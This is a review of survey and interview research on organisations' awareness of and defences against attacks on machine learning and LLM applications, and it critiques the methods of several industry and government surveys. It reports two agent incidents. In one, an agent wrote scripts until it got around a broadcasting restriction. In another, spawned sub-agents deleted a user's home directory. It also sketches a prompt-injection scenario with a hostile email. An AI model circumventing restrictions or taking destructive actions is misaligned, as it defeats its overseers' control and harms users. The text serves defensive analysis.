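The 40 respondents who said that they knew machine learning security worried more about the real attacks and reported more protective measures. Grosse and colleagues do not conclude that training leads to protection, since knowledge may cause concern or concerned people may go and learn. The measures on their list also included documentation and incident response, so a high count may reflect a company's general diligence more than its ability to stop a poisoning attack.

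### Security staff who do not know machine learning, and engineers who leave security to others

Low awareness can mean either that a security analyst with years of experience defending networks has not learned how a model works, or that a machine learning engineer understands an attack but assumes someone else is responsible for dealing with it.

Siva Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts expected the algorithms in popular machine learning toolkits to be secure against manipulation already. The researchers attribute this to the analysts' experience with conventional software, where they assume that a library from Google or Facebook has been through security testing. That assumption is reasonable for a library's code, but a model can be easy to fool even when the code contains no bug. The security professionals whom David C met made a similar mistake about prompt injection,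 because their experience had also taught them to expect something that the new systems do not provide.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* to look for causes of the lack of defences besides missing knowledge, the usual explanation. (Kakkad and colleagues put the sample at 21.) They found three main barriers: institutions gave practitioners little motivation and few educational resources, practitioners could not assess the risk well enough to decide what to do, and organisations' structures and goals favoured other work. A course might help with the resources and perhaps with assessing risk, but it would do little for an engineer whose manager rewards accuracy and delivery dates.

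If the divide is real, people with a security background should worry about these attacks more than people with a machine learning background. Kakkad and colleagues tested this with an online survey of professionals. Education and work experience in security were both linked to concern about attacks (p = 0.017 and 0.035). A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong by chance if none exists. Neither of the two measures of machine learning background was linked to concern (p = 0.101 and 0.056).

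This is weak confirmation because the survey had only 12 respondents. Ten of them had worked in machine learning, which leaves only two to compare them with. The p-value of 0.056 is just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, so a changed answer from one person could well have moved it below. The researchers also ran six such tests, and the simplest correction for multiple tests lowers the cut-off to about 0.008, which neither security result meets. The sample is also older than the publication date suggests, since the researchers did some of their recruiting at a conference for women in cybersecurity in 2023.

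The larger survey by Grosse and colleagues is a better test of this divide, and it shows a less clear one than the 12-person survey suggests. Respondents from IT security companies were more concerned than others about three of the attacks, but knowledge of machine learning was also linked to concern about evasion and membership inference.

Conventional security answers also persist in the newer sample. Two of the 12 professionals thought basic security hygiene could prevent attacks on machine learning, and one stressed encrypting data to make it tamper-proof. Encryption is good practice, but the email about the late invoice would still have reached the assistant unchanged. Students may not be much better prepared. Kakkad and colleagues separately surveyed 15 students, of whom nine had learned about web attacks from hacking exercises and one had learned about adversarial machine learning.

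### Developers who use and build LLM tools

Once developers began using LLMs in their own work, researchers could also ask them whether the code a model writes is safe to use. This concern is separate from attacks on the model, and a developer can be careful about one without ever having thought about the other.

Tabarsi, Reichert and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development*, interviewed 16 professional developers between March and July 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. They asked how the developers checked generated code and how secure they thought it was. Fifteen modified the code before using it, and 12 described simply copying and pasting it, so at least 11 did both, presumably on different occasions. Ten checked whether the output matched what they expected, and four used external testing tools.

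Those checks are better at catching code that fails than code that is unsafe. A login form with an SQL injection flaw works correctly for honest users, so a developer who compares its output with what she expected will see nothing wrong. She could find the flaw by reading the code line by line, but only if she knows what it looks like. The interviewees were early adopters, and they were probably more interested in the tools' weaknesses than most. The researchers found them through technology meetups, personal contacts and LinkedIn.

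Forum discussions show what people bring up when no researcher is asking. For *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants*, Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues (2026) collected 14,253 comments from Stack Overflow, Reddit and Hacker News about GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. Filtering left 383 comments about security, privacy or trust, written between June 2021 and March 2025. Only 20 of these came from Stack Overflow, where people mostly ask how to get something working.

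The researchers sorted the comments into four areas of concern: leaks and tampering involving the training data, insecure code suggestions, licensing, and too much trust in the tool. Comments about attacks on the assistant itself mostly concerned its training data. Some users worried that someone could fill public code repositories with malicious examples, and one user on Hacker News thought it would be fun to pollute Copilot with falsely licensed code. Prompt injection came up less often than this kind of poisoning, though it is more prominent in the paper's abstract, which gives it as an example of one of the four concerns.

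The small number of mentions is a poor measure of ignorance. The term "prompt injection" did not exist for about the first third of the period, and a tool that suggests code for a person to accept lets an attacker do less than an agent that runs commands.

The filtering may have lowered the count further. The researchers first searched all three sites for 266 security terms and checked the Stack Overflow and Hacker News results by hand. Reddit had too many results for that, so they kept only the comments that contained one of six words: violate, privacy, insecure, leak, trust or security. This would have excluded a Reddit comment that said somebody could hide a prompt injection in a project's instructions but used none of those words.

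For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners at 12 organisations between February and May 2026. The interviewees built coding agents, which can read a project, run commands and change files with little supervision, or the models and infrastructure behind them. Fifteen of the 20 worked at large technology companies. The researchers then surveyed 80 other builders, who rated the findings.

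Interviewees in this group reported that teams were sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that might hold the agent back, even when they recognised the risk. "Everyone knows it is dangerous", one said, but for the sake of efficiency "we run with our eyes closed". Agents had already caused problems. In one production system, an agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In another case, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

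Neither incident involved an attacker. Both are cases of excessive agency, but the remedies that Lyu and colleagues recommend would also limit the damage from a prompt injection. They argue that restrictions on high-risk actions should be enforced outside the prompt, through software that intercepts the agent's commands, narrow permissions, isolated environments and explicit human approval. Of the survey respondents who rated this advice, 80.8% considered it effective. Their ratings don't show whether they followed the advice, so the figure cannot by itself establish a gap between what they think works and what they do.

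The large apparent change since 2020, when the analyst found the subject futuristic, is surely partly real, but it may also reflect who took part in the studies. The earlier researchers asked small European firms and ordinary users of machine learning, while Lyu and colleagues deliberately favoured large companies that adopt new technology early. Lyu and colleagues also don't say how many interviewees described this reluctance. A developer who adds a mail plugin to a support assistant at a mid-sized retailer might well sound more like the 2020 participants.

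The interviews provide even less evidence of how well builders understand prompt injection. Tabarsi and colleagues' security questions were about the code that ChatGPT produced. Lyu and colleagues asked broadly about workflows, challenges and skills, and safety came up as one challenge among several. To test that understanding, researchers would have to show developers a case like the late invoice and ask them to explain what went wrong.

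### Why people do not act

Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to explain in their own words why an attack did or did not matter to them. The table shows three common reasons respondents gave for why an attack did not matter. A reply could contain more than one reason, and the figures include only the reasons on which both researchers agreed.

| Reason | Poisoning (51 replies) | Evasion (49) | Membership inference (45) | Model stealing (40) |
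|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker cannot reach the data or model | 14 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| The attack does not apply to this use | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| An attacker would not or could not do it | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Many of these answers are sound. One respondent's training data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran, so outsiders had few opportunities to poison it. Someone who has examined a threat and found that it does not apply is fully aware of it, and a survey that counts the missing control as negligence misclassifies them.

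The argument that an attacker cannot reach the system is much weaker for LLM products. A support assistant is built to read messages from outsiders, and a coding agent may read web pages and other people's code. An engineer who learned to ask who can tamper with the training data may correctly answer "nobody" and still leave the product open to attacks through the text it reads.

Tools also change what an attacker can gain. Seven of the 15 participants in the study by Bieringer and colleagues doubted attackers' motives or abilities. One, who worked on medical software, wondered what anyone could achieve by fooling the model. That is a fair question if the model only labels data. But if it can open a price file and send mail, an attacker could trick it into sending out the prices. The risk begins when somebody connects the plugin, which may be long after the team last thought about threats.

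The best reason to wait is that other problems are more urgent. A respondent in the 139-person survey argued that traditional attacks still seemed the most common, and the small number of injections in OWASP's incident data fits that view. A company with one security engineer may be right to fix its passwords first. Not having seen an attack is a weaker reason to wait, because Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect attacks on machine learning. One of Bieringer's participants was unconcerned about poisoning roughly because they had not seen it happen.

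Other people think that someone else is responsible. One participant in the European interviews called machine learning security a "concern of the other teams", and another held the client responsible. In the 2020 interviews, organisations passed the responsibility to their suppliers. One respondent, who used machine learning as a service, expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. An LLM provider can train its model to resist stray instructions, but it cannot know that a particular customer's assistant has access to a price file it doesn't need.

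Relying on the provider also creates work. The builders interviewed by Lyu and colleagues described model updates that changed their agents' behaviour without any change on their side. A support desk that tested its assistant against hostile emails in March may therefore find that it responds differently in April. After such an update, the assistant might stop following an instruction in its prompt, but a read-only login would still prevent it from changing data.

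Responsibility for security may also be changing. Lyu and colleagues found that the boundaries between researchers, engineers and product managers were shrinking, and one interviewee trained the model, built the agent and wrote the user interface. Someone in that position has no other team to leave security to, but there may also be nobody whose job is to object when a safeguard reduces performance.

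Some people don't act because they believe they already have defences. Nine of Bieringer's 15 participants thought that techniques they already used worked as defences, though they had sometimes adopted them for other reasons. Three had people checking data or results but didn't think of this as security. These checks may well have made the model safer, but if nobody recognises them as a defence, a manager could replace them with automated ones to save money and no one would raise security as an objection.

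Safeguards can also worsen results that the company measures. About two thirds of the professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues thought that security practices would affect accuracy more than any other aspect of a model. Developers can measure lost accuracy, but they usually have no figure for the attacks that a safeguard prevents. Lyu and colleagues list security among the qualities that the usual tests for coding agents do not measure, so a team that uses those tests to guide its work would not see better results from making its agent safer.

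Motivation therefore depends partly on what an organisation rewards. A developer who cares a great deal about security may still spend her time on the feature her manager wants. All 28 organisations in the 2020 interviews said that AI security was important, but 22 were not ready to assign it to anyone. Mink and colleagues also describe the lack of motivation as institutional.

Outside pressure can change those priorities. Several of Bieringer's participants brought up the EU's data protection law before the interviewers had mentioned privacy, and one said the law meant the company could not simply ignore security. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that legislation could raise awareness of attacks on machine learning in the same way. Companies could also respond by writing a policy document and doing little else, as is common with legislation.

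In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents reported more protective measures if someone had already circumvented their systems, if they expected to become a target, or if their organisation had used machine learning for longer. Company size made no significant difference. If bad experiences are part of what gets companies to act, prompt injection may not have that effect, since its victims may never notice it.

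## Surveys by governments, international bodies and professional associations

Interviews can show how an engineer misunderstands an attack, but finding out how many companies have protected themselves against it requires asking many companies the same question. Three surveys that did this disagree badly if their results are taken at face value. Two are from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) covered businesses in selected sectors, and its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered businesses of nearly every kind. The third, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), draws on answers from security chiefs, chief executives and other leaders in 92 countries.

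| | Selected UK sectors | UK businesses | International leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 10 January to 13 February 2024 | August to December 2025 | 25 August to 1 October 2025 |
| Respondents | 350 businesses | 2,112 businesses | 804 people |
| Selection | Quotas by sector, no weighting | Random sample, weighted | No random selection or weighting described |
| Base of the AI question | 239 businesses using AI | The 31% using, adopting or considering AI | The respondents' organisations |
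| What they were asked about | Security practices specific to their AI | Practices to manage the risks of using AI | A process to assess AI tools before deployment |
| Yes | 40% | 24% | 64% |

The AI questions in the two UK surveys do not cover prompt injection or what an AI system is allowed to do. A respondent could therefore answer yes because it limited an AI system to read-only access to email, or because it sent a memo asking staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot.

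### What 239 AI users reported in 2024

IFF Research, which ran the 2024 survey, aimed for 50 interviews in each of seven groups of sectors. DSIT had picked sectors where many businesses were likely to use AI, and others, such as energy and water, where an attack could do the public the most harm. Interviewers called 10,924 businesses and completed 350 interviews, a response rate of 3%. That rate understates participation among eligible businesses, because 1,059 of those called neither used AI nor planned to and so did not qualify. But 486 businesses refused, more than took part, and the survey has no information on how well they protect their AI.

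The interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for cyber security. If the business already used AI, they asked whether it had specific security practices or processes "in place explicitly regarding the AI technology you deploy". Of the 239 businesses using AI, 40% said yes, 47% said no and 13% did not know. The share with such practices would be 53% if all the unsure businesses had them, but respondents who don't know whether a control exists are unlikely to be testing it.

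In a follow-up question, interviewers asked 150 businesses to summarise their practices, or the ones they intended to have once their AI was running, and 29% could not. The most common answer was "firewalls for AI" (27%), followed by keeping personal data from third parties (19%). Businesses also named AI-driven tools that look for signs of an attack (5%), which use AI in defence but do not secure the company's own AI, and cyber insurance (2%), which pays out after the damage. None of the categories DSIT published describes a limit on what an AI system may open or send.

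About 55 of those 150 businesses were only planning to use AI. If current users and planners were equally likely to be unable to describe a practice, about 28% of current users had one they could describe, compared with the 40% that claimed to have one.

When a business says it has no AI-specific practices, that answer is also hard to interpret. About one in ten of these businesses said their general security practices already covered AI. Some of them may be right, since a general rule of least privilege would also cover a support assistant. 14% said they didn't use AI for anything sensitive, and 14% said they had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it.

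Of the 239 businesses that used AI, 132 (55%) used natural language processing and generation, the category that includes ChatGPT. The rest used only other kinds of AI, such as image recognition, where prompt injection is usually not the main worry. The survey's summary says that 38% of businesses "currently using AI" used natural language processing and generation, but that figure is a share of all 350 businesses, including those that only planned to use AI.

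### What weighting would have done

The 350 businesses are not representative of UK businesses as a whole. Micro businesses, which have one to nine employees, made up 39% of the sample. They make up 81% of UK businesses with employees, according to the technical report on the later survey by DSIT. The 2024 survey oversampled larger businesses so that there would be enough of them to analyse.

Weighting can correct for this by making some answers count more than others, so that each group's share of the result matches its share of the population. In the 2024 survey, each micro business would have had a weight of about two, and each larger business a weight of about a third. DSIT decided against weighting because such large weights would have left too little usable information in a small sample. It therefore warns that the results are not representative.

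Among micro businesses using AI, 31% had AI-specific practices. A rough estimate for larger businesses using AI is 46%, which assumes that micro businesses made up 39% of AI users, as they did of the whole sample.

- In the sample: 0.39 × 31% + 0.61 × 46% = 40%
- With the UK's mix of sizes: 0.81 × 31% + 0.19 × 46% = 34%

The second figure is rough, because larger businesses use AI more often and weighting cannot account for the sectors the survey left out. But it suggests 40% is too high for the country as a whole.

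### A new question in a random sample

The Cyber Security Breaches Survey began in 2016 and first included questions about AI in its 2025/2026 edition. The research company Ipsos conducted that edition by telephone and online, selecting businesses at random from a list. Random selection lets statisticians calculate how far a result is likely to be from the true figure. For a result near 50%, DSIT gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points either way. But random selection doesn't ensure that businesses respond, and Ipsos completed 2,112 interviews from the 60,011 businesses it selected.

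This sample also contained too many larger businesses, but this time DSIT corrected for that by weighting the results by size, sector and region. Weighting made the results less precise, because the answers that counted most came from relatively few businesses. The 2,112 interviews gave results as precise as 1,376 interviews from a simple random sample would have. The survey excluded sole traders, public bodies other than educational institutions, and businesses without any IT or online presence.

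Ipsos first asked every business about its use of AI, a term that covered ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as well as machine learning. Of these businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Ipsos then asked only these three groups, 31% of the total, whether they had specific cyber security practices or processes "to manage the risks from the use of AI technology". The table shows their answers as numbers per 1,000 UK businesses.

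| Answer | Share of those asked | Per 1,000 businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24% | 74 |
| No, but may introduce them within 12 months | 38% | 118 |
| No, and no plans | 31% | 96 |
| Remainder, presumably "don't know" | 7% | 22 |
| Not asked | – | 690 |

So 24% of 31% is about 7% of all businesses, or roughly 105,000 of the 1.4 million in the UK that have employees. The figure for charities is also about 7%. Most of the other 93% of businesses were never asked, so the result doesn't show that they are all unprotected. Only about 21% of all businesses said no, and 45% had said that AI was not relevant to them.

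Some of the 45% may be mistaken. In micro businesses, most respondents were owners, chief executives or other senior managers, and only 3% had an IT role. An owner who considers AI irrelevant may not know that an employee drafts customer letters in ChatGPT. A survey of the people in charge will generally miss such unsanctioned use, known as shadow AI.

DSIT describes the 38% as businesses planning to introduce practices in the next 12 months, but the answer that Ipsos read to them was that they "may" do so. A respondent who had not thought about the subject before the call could truthfully agree to that.

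The section on AI breaks down adoption by business size, with 39% of medium and 45% of large businesses having adopted some tools, but it gives the 24% only for businesses as a whole. The missing breakdown matters because similar measures in the survey vary greatly with size. For example, 31% of micro businesses and 89% of large ones have formal cyber security policies.

The margin of error on the 24% must be wider than for the full sample because fewer businesses answered. If the effective sample shrank in proportion, the margin is about 4 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 20% and 28%. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) praised the statistics as clear and insightful, but found the presentation of uncertainty too complicated and recommended stating the margins plainly.

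Ipsos also held 44 longer interviews, one of them with a small business in utilities or production whose only AI system was a chatbot on its website. The respondent called it "very restricted" and said that using it was "like talking to our website". A chatbot that can only repeat public information has nothing confidential to leak. At best, a yes to the question about practices might refer to a restriction like this, though the respondent might not have thought of it as a security practice.

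### Why 40% and 24% are not a trend

The 16-point difference between the two UK figures, recorded less than two years apart, does not show that protection fell, mainly because the figures have different bases. The 40% is a share of businesses that were using AI, while the 24% is a share of a wider group, about a third of which had not yet adopted any AI and so had little reason to have practices for it.

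The wider base and weighting for the UK's mix of business sizes could lower the figure from 40% to 24% without any business changing its behaviour. Businesses that had already adopted AI made up 68% of those asked (21 of the 31 percentage points). If 34% of these adopters had practices, as in the weighted estimate for 2024, and only 3% of the businesses still adopting or considering AI did, the overall figure would be 24%.

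- 0.68 × 34% + 0.32 × 3% = 24%

The 3% is an invented figure, and a real decline is also possible, since businesses that adopt a technology late may take less care over it. But at most 35% of adopters could have practices (7.4 divided by 21), and only if every business with practices had already adopted AI.

The wording also changed. The 2024 question covered only practices that "explicitly" concerned the AI, and businesses could answer only yes, no or don't know. The 2025 question covered practices for managing risks from the use of AI, and a business without any could answer that it might introduce some. A respondent who was slightly embarrassed to have nothing in place could choose that answer instead of yes.

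Even figures that agree can mislead. The report on the 2024 survey estimated that 21% of the businesses whose AI use it could establish were using AI, and 21% is also the adoption figure for 2025. This does not show that adoption stood still. The earlier estimate comes from sectors that DSIT had chosen partly for their high use of AI. (It is also hard to reproduce, since 239 users among the 1,409 businesses that either completed the interview or had no plans for AI would be 17%.)

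### The World Economic Forum's two readings

The Forum asked twice whether organisations had a process "to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". In the 2025 edition 37% said yes, and in the 2026 edition 64% did. Each edition came out in January of the year it is named for, so the answers date from the autumns of 2024 and 2025.

The 64% includes both the 40% of organisations that, according to the World Economic Forum, reviewed their AI tools periodically and the 24% that assessed them once. (This 24% is unrelated to DSIT's.) A support desk that checked its assistant before launch and never again would therefore count as a yes. The difference between periodic and one-time checks matters a good deal for AI agents, given the model updates that Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described.

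The sample grew from 321 qualified respondents in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) to 804 in the 2026 edition. The 804 included 316 chief information security officers (CISOs), 105 chief executives and 123 other top executives. The remaining third came from groups such as academics, civil society and public-sector security leaders. Neither edition's appendix describes random selection or weighting to keep the mix of organisations constant.

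Chance is unlikely to explain the 27-point rise, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points if both samples had been random. A change in who answered could explain more of it. But if the second sample contained 321 organisations just like the first ones, still at 37%, the other 483 would have needed a rate of 82% to bring the total to 64%. There is no obvious reason for newcomers to be that much better prepared, so some of the increase is probably real, though how much is unknown.

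Respondents may also have learned which answer was expected. By late 2025 it was slightly embarrassing for a security chief to admit having no process for assessing AI tools. Neither the Forum nor DSIT asked respondents to show their process.

### What the leaders were worried about

The Forum also asked about concern, so its surveys could in principle measure the implementation gap. The 2025 edition made a similar comparison. eTrade for all's summary, *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, reports that 66% of organisations expected AI to have a major impact on cybersecurity, while only 37% had a process for assessing AI tools. The Forum saw this as a paradox. But respondents may have been thinking of better phishing or better defences, and neither requires a company to assess its own tools.

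The 2026 edition comes closer. In it, 87% of respondents said that AI vulnerabilities had increased over the past year, more than for any other risk on the list, and 64% had a process, a difference of 23 points. The World Economic Forum reports that the 87% identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk, but respondents were asked only whether each risk had increased, decreased or stayed the same. They could say that several had increased, and 77% said so of fraud and phishing. Respondents could also believe that a risk had grown in general without believing that their own assistant was exposed to it.

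In 2026, chief executives surveyed by the Forum ranked AI vulnerabilities second among the risks that most concerned them for their own organisation, after fraud and phishing. AI vulnerabilities had not been in their top three the year before. CISOs did not place them in the top three in either year, naming ransomware, supply chain disruption and, in 2026, software flaws. CISOs, who are closer to the systems, may have been less concerned about AI than chief executives because they underestimated the threat or because they had a better idea of which attacks their networks faced.

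Respondents also chose the security issue of generative AI that worried them most. Between the two editions, the share choosing data leaks rose from 22% to 34%, and the share choosing more capable attackers fell from 47% to 29%. The World Economic Forum calls this a turning point. Attention does seem to have shifted from attacks that use AI towards risks from a company's own AI, although "data leaks" includes both leaks caused by a hostile email and leaks caused by a careless employee. Among chief executives, 15% chose the technical security of AI systems themselves, though each could pick only one issue.

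Some of the World Economic Forum's most quotable contrasts are based on very few people. Chief executives of highly resilient organisations ranked AI vulnerabilities first, while those of insufficiently resilient ones ranked them fourth. The Forum concludes that resilient organisations are more attuned to new risks. It doesn't report the size of either group, but the percentages for the less resilient chief executives (6%, 13%, 19%, 25%, 31%, 38%, 56% and 63%) are what a group of 16 would produce. In a group that small, two different answers can move a risk by several ranks.

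### How 24% and 64% can both be right

The sizes of the organisations surveyed probably explain much of the difference between 24% and 64%. Timing does not, because DSIT and the World Economic Forum did their fieldwork in the same months of 2025. The 2024 survey classed businesses with 250 or more employees as large, while the Forum classes employers with up to 1,000 as small and has a separate group for those with more than 100,000. In DSIT's weighted results, 97% of businesses have fewer than 50 employees, and many have no IT staff. The Forum's respondents included 316 CISOs, a role that very small firms rarely have.

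To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that 23% of small firms and 65% of bigger ones have some security process for AI (these rates are invented).

- A sample with 97% small firms: 0.97 × 23% + 0.03 × 65% = 24%
- A sample with 97% bigger firms: 0.03 × 23% + 0.97 × 65% = 64%

Two researchers could get both results in the same country in the same week, and neither would have made a mistake.

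The questions also concern different activities. The Forum asks about assessment before deployment, which takes place when a company buys or launches a tool and may be a form that the supplier fills in. DSIT asks about practices to manage the risks of use, which have to exist while people and agents are working with the tool. A company that assessed its support assistant thoroughly, approved it and gave it access to the whole mailbox would answer yes to the Forum's question. A company that skipped the assessment but gave the assistant a read-only login could answer yes to DSIT's, and it would be better protected against the email about the late invoice.

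DSIT also asked a question closer to the Forum's, about how far businesses considered cyber security when buying new software of any kind. Overall, 22% considered it to a large extent, compared with 54% of medium businesses and 69% of large ones. This difference by business size, within a single random sample, is as wide as the gap between DSIT's AI figure and the Forum's. It does not prove that large British businesses assess their AI tools as often as the Forum's respondents do.

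The 24% is the better starting point for a minister who wants to know how many British businesses need help, although it leaves out everyone who thinks AI is irrelevant. The 64% is more useful to the security chief of a multinational who wants to know what her peers claim to do. Neither figure measures how many assistants would resist a hostile email.

### How few time series there are

None of these three surveys provides a true time series on the security of AI systems, which would require the same question, the same kind of respondents and the same base each time. The UK's two figures come from different surveys, and the Forum repeated its question, but its sample had more than doubled.

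The British Breaches Survey already contains several such series on other subjects. The share of businesses that require two-factor authentication, where logging in takes more than a password, rose from 40% to 47% between the last two editions. This rise is believable because the question and the sampling stayed the same. After DSIT reworded the question on breaches and attacks for 2023/2024, it stopped comparing the results with earlier years. It also does not compare the series with the government surveys of 2012 to 2015, whose respondents selected themselves online and came more often from large businesses. By that standard, DSIT would not accept the Forum's rise from 37% to 64% as a trend.

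Professional associations such as ISACA, whose members audit and govern information technology, and ISC2, which certifies security staff, can put the same questions to much the same population every year. So can SANS, which trains security staff. But members of such bodies are more likely than most people to work somewhere that takes security seriously, so their answers would overstate how well prepared companies in general are. A change in membership can also look like progress. Suppose that 20% of members at small firms and 60% of members at large firms work under an AI security policy. If the share of respondents from large firms grows from 40% to 60%, the total rises from 36% to 44% although no company has written a new policy. The same caution applies to the opt-in panels that vendors survey.

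The AI question in the Breaches Survey could become the first proper time series if DSIT repeats it unchanged. Even then, each year's figure would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so a rise from 24% to 28% could be due to chance. The figure would have to move by roughly 6 points to rule that out.

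## Industry surveys on language model applications

DSIT asked British businesses one broad question about securing AI. Security companies have asked more detailed questions, such as whether an organisation filters prompts or tests its LLM applications. But none reports choosing respondents at random, and most sell protection against the dangers they ask about.

### Where the respondents came from

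Lakera sells protection for LLM applications. Its first poll ran for eight days in May 2024 and drew 1,000 responses, according to Lakera's *While GenAI Adoption Surges, Report Shows Security Preparedness Lags* (2024). That announcement calls the respondents cybersecurity experts, though Lakera's *GenAI Security Readiness Report 2024* (2024) also mentions developers and data scientists. The second poll, in Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), ran from June to August 2025 and drew 183 valid responses. Lakera recruited through its professional network, industry mailing lists and invitations to people who play Gandalf, its online game about tricking a model. Gandalf players know better than most developers that prompt injection works, and Lakera acknowledges that its respondents may be unusually security-conscious.

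For the *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, the research firm Emerald Research surveyed 450 security leaders, managers and practitioners in early 2025. About half were probably leaders, since Cobalt's *CISO Perspectives Report 2025* (2025) describes 225 executives whom the same firm surveyed at the same time. Those executives worked at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees, so their half of the sample included none of the small firms that make up nearly all of DSIT's population.

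The largest of these samples is in Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Darktrace, a security vendor, had AimPoint Group survey 1,540 security professionals in 14 countries online in October and November 2025. Most of them held leadership roles. (The shares Darktrace gives for each role add up to 110%, so some people may have counted twice.)

Lenny Zeltser, a Faculty Fellow at SANS, and Sounil Yu, who created a planning grid called the Cyber Defense Matrix, ran a survey in the summer of 2026. SANS Institute (2026) publicised it with an open call to the security community. Zeltser (2026) reports over 300 respondents in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*. The survey's categories come from a similar grid for AI that the two men promote, though they weren't selling a filter or a test.

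### What they feared

In Cobalt's survey, 72% of respondents cited attacks related to generative AI, the class of models that produce text, images or code, as a top IT risk. ITPro's *Cyber professionals call for a 'strategic pause' on AI adoption* reported that 72% cited them as their top IT risk. Cobalt itself uses both "a top IT risk" and "the top IT risk", but the first is correct. Risks from third-party software got 66%, exploited vulnerabilities 48%, and phishing and malware 41%. The four figures appear to come from the same question, and if so, respondents could choose several answers, because the total is 227%. The figures don't show how many respondents would have put generative AI first.

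Cobalt also asked which problems with AI most concerned the respondents' companies. Disclosure of sensitive information came first with 46%, and prompt injection came seventh of eight with 30%. OWASP's contributors have always ranked prompt injection first, but the two groups don't necessarily disagree. A security manager worried about an email containing instructions that make a language model leak company data could choose either answer, since prompt injection is the attack and disclosure is its result.

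The wording of the options probably affected the answers too. "Inaccurate data" worried 40% of Cobalt's respondents and "hallucination" only 18%, although a hallucination is a false statement by a model, which is much the same problem. Prompt injection may likewise have ranked low partly because its name is technical.

Darktrace didn't include prompt injection in its list of concerns. The most common concern was exposure of sensitive data (61%), followed by violations of data security and privacy (56%) and misuse or abuse of AI tools (51%). The misuse category is broad enough to include both an outsider who steers a support assistant and an employee who asks it for a colleague's salary.

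Lakera reports that the share of respondents naming privacy as a top risk fell from 73% to 46% between its two polls. It interprets this as privacy becoming a matter of routine compliance while attention moves to hostile misuse and agents. But the next two risks also fell, unauthorised access from 46% to 34% and novel vulnerabilities from 39% to 29%. Respondents could select several risks, so all three shares would fall if people selected fewer risks in 2025. The second poll may also have reached different kinds of people, and it had less than a fifth as many respondents as the first.

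### What they had in place

The headline result of Lakera's 2024 poll was that 95% of experts had low confidence in their generative AI security, but this figure apparently includes everyone except the 5% who were highly confident. The 2025 poll shows why that is misleading. On a scale from 1 to 5, 4% chose the highest level of confidence, so the same method would give 96% with low confidence, but only 40% chose 1 or 2, and 41% chose 3.

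In the 2024 results, 22% did threat modelling specific to AI, which means working out in advance how someone could attack a system. This is the closest the results come to reporting a security control rather than respondents' confidence in their defences. In 2025, 55% of respondents were at organisations still planning or exploring generative AI, so many of them may have been rating defences for systems that did not exist yet.

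Lakera asked the same people about confidence and concern, and concludes that confidence doesn't reliably reduce concern, but its own figures suggest otherwise. About four in ten respondents with high confidence were highly concerned (8% of all respondents out of 19%), compared with about two thirds of those with low confidence (26% out of 40%). The groups are small. The decimals in the published percentages are impossible for 183 people but fit 170, which would mean 33 respondents had high confidence.

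In Cobalt's survey, 66% said their organisations regularly ran security assessments of products powered by generative AI. A heading in the same report reverses this result by giving the share as only a third. If everyone answered both questions, the gap between the 72% who named generative AI attacks and the 66% who reported regular testing is six percentage points. Reporting instead that a third do not test makes the shortfall sound much larger.

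That gap doesn't show the share of organisations that were worried but did not test, which could be anywhere from 6%, if nearly everyone who skipped testing was unworried, to 34%, if everyone who skipped it was worried. The gap also depends on which fear is compared with testing. Using the 30% that chose prompt injection, the best-known attack, gives a gap of minus 36 points, because more organisations tested their products than chose it.

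Darktrace gave respondents a list of controls against the risks of generative AI and LLMs. The most common were identity or role-based controls for "AI tool access" (60%) and data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential data leaving the organisation (54%). Fewer respondents (34%) had prompt filtering and other controls on inputs and outputs, and 4% had no controls. The top answer could mean rules about which employees may use a tool or rules about which files the tool may open. Only the second kind would have kept the support assistant away from the price list.

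Data loss prevention is a reasonable response to the fear of exposing data, since it might have caught the price file as it was being sent. The percentages for the fear and for the control differ by seven points, if all 1,540 respondents answered both questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Stated concern | Stated control or preparation | Implementation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera, 2024 | 1,000 | 34% cited data privacy and security as a barrier to adoption | 22% did AI-specific threat modelling | None: a barrier to adoption is not a recognised threat |
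| Lakera, 2025 | 183 | 49% highly concerned about vulnerabilities | 15% rated themselves well prepared | None: a self-rating is not a control |
| Cobalt, 2025 | 450 | 72% named generative AI attacks as a top risk | 66% ran regular security assessments | 6 points, but the concern includes attacks that testing does not address |
| Darktrace, 2026 | 1,540 | 61% exposure of sensitive data | 54% data loss prevention | 7 points, assuming the same base |
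| Zeltser and Yu, 2026 | Over 300 | Data flowing through agents and agents' credentials named most often | Both among the assets least likely to have dedicated controls | None: ranks, not percentages |

Small gaps are not very reassuring when the control is as loosely defined as "regular security assessments". IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 71% of CISOs haven't tested their AI systems at all. If two thirds of organisations tested regularly, at most one third could have done no testing. The surveys have different samples and dates, and their respondents probably also mean different things by a test. A routine scan of a website with a chatbot could count as a security assessment even if nobody sent the chatbot a hostile message.

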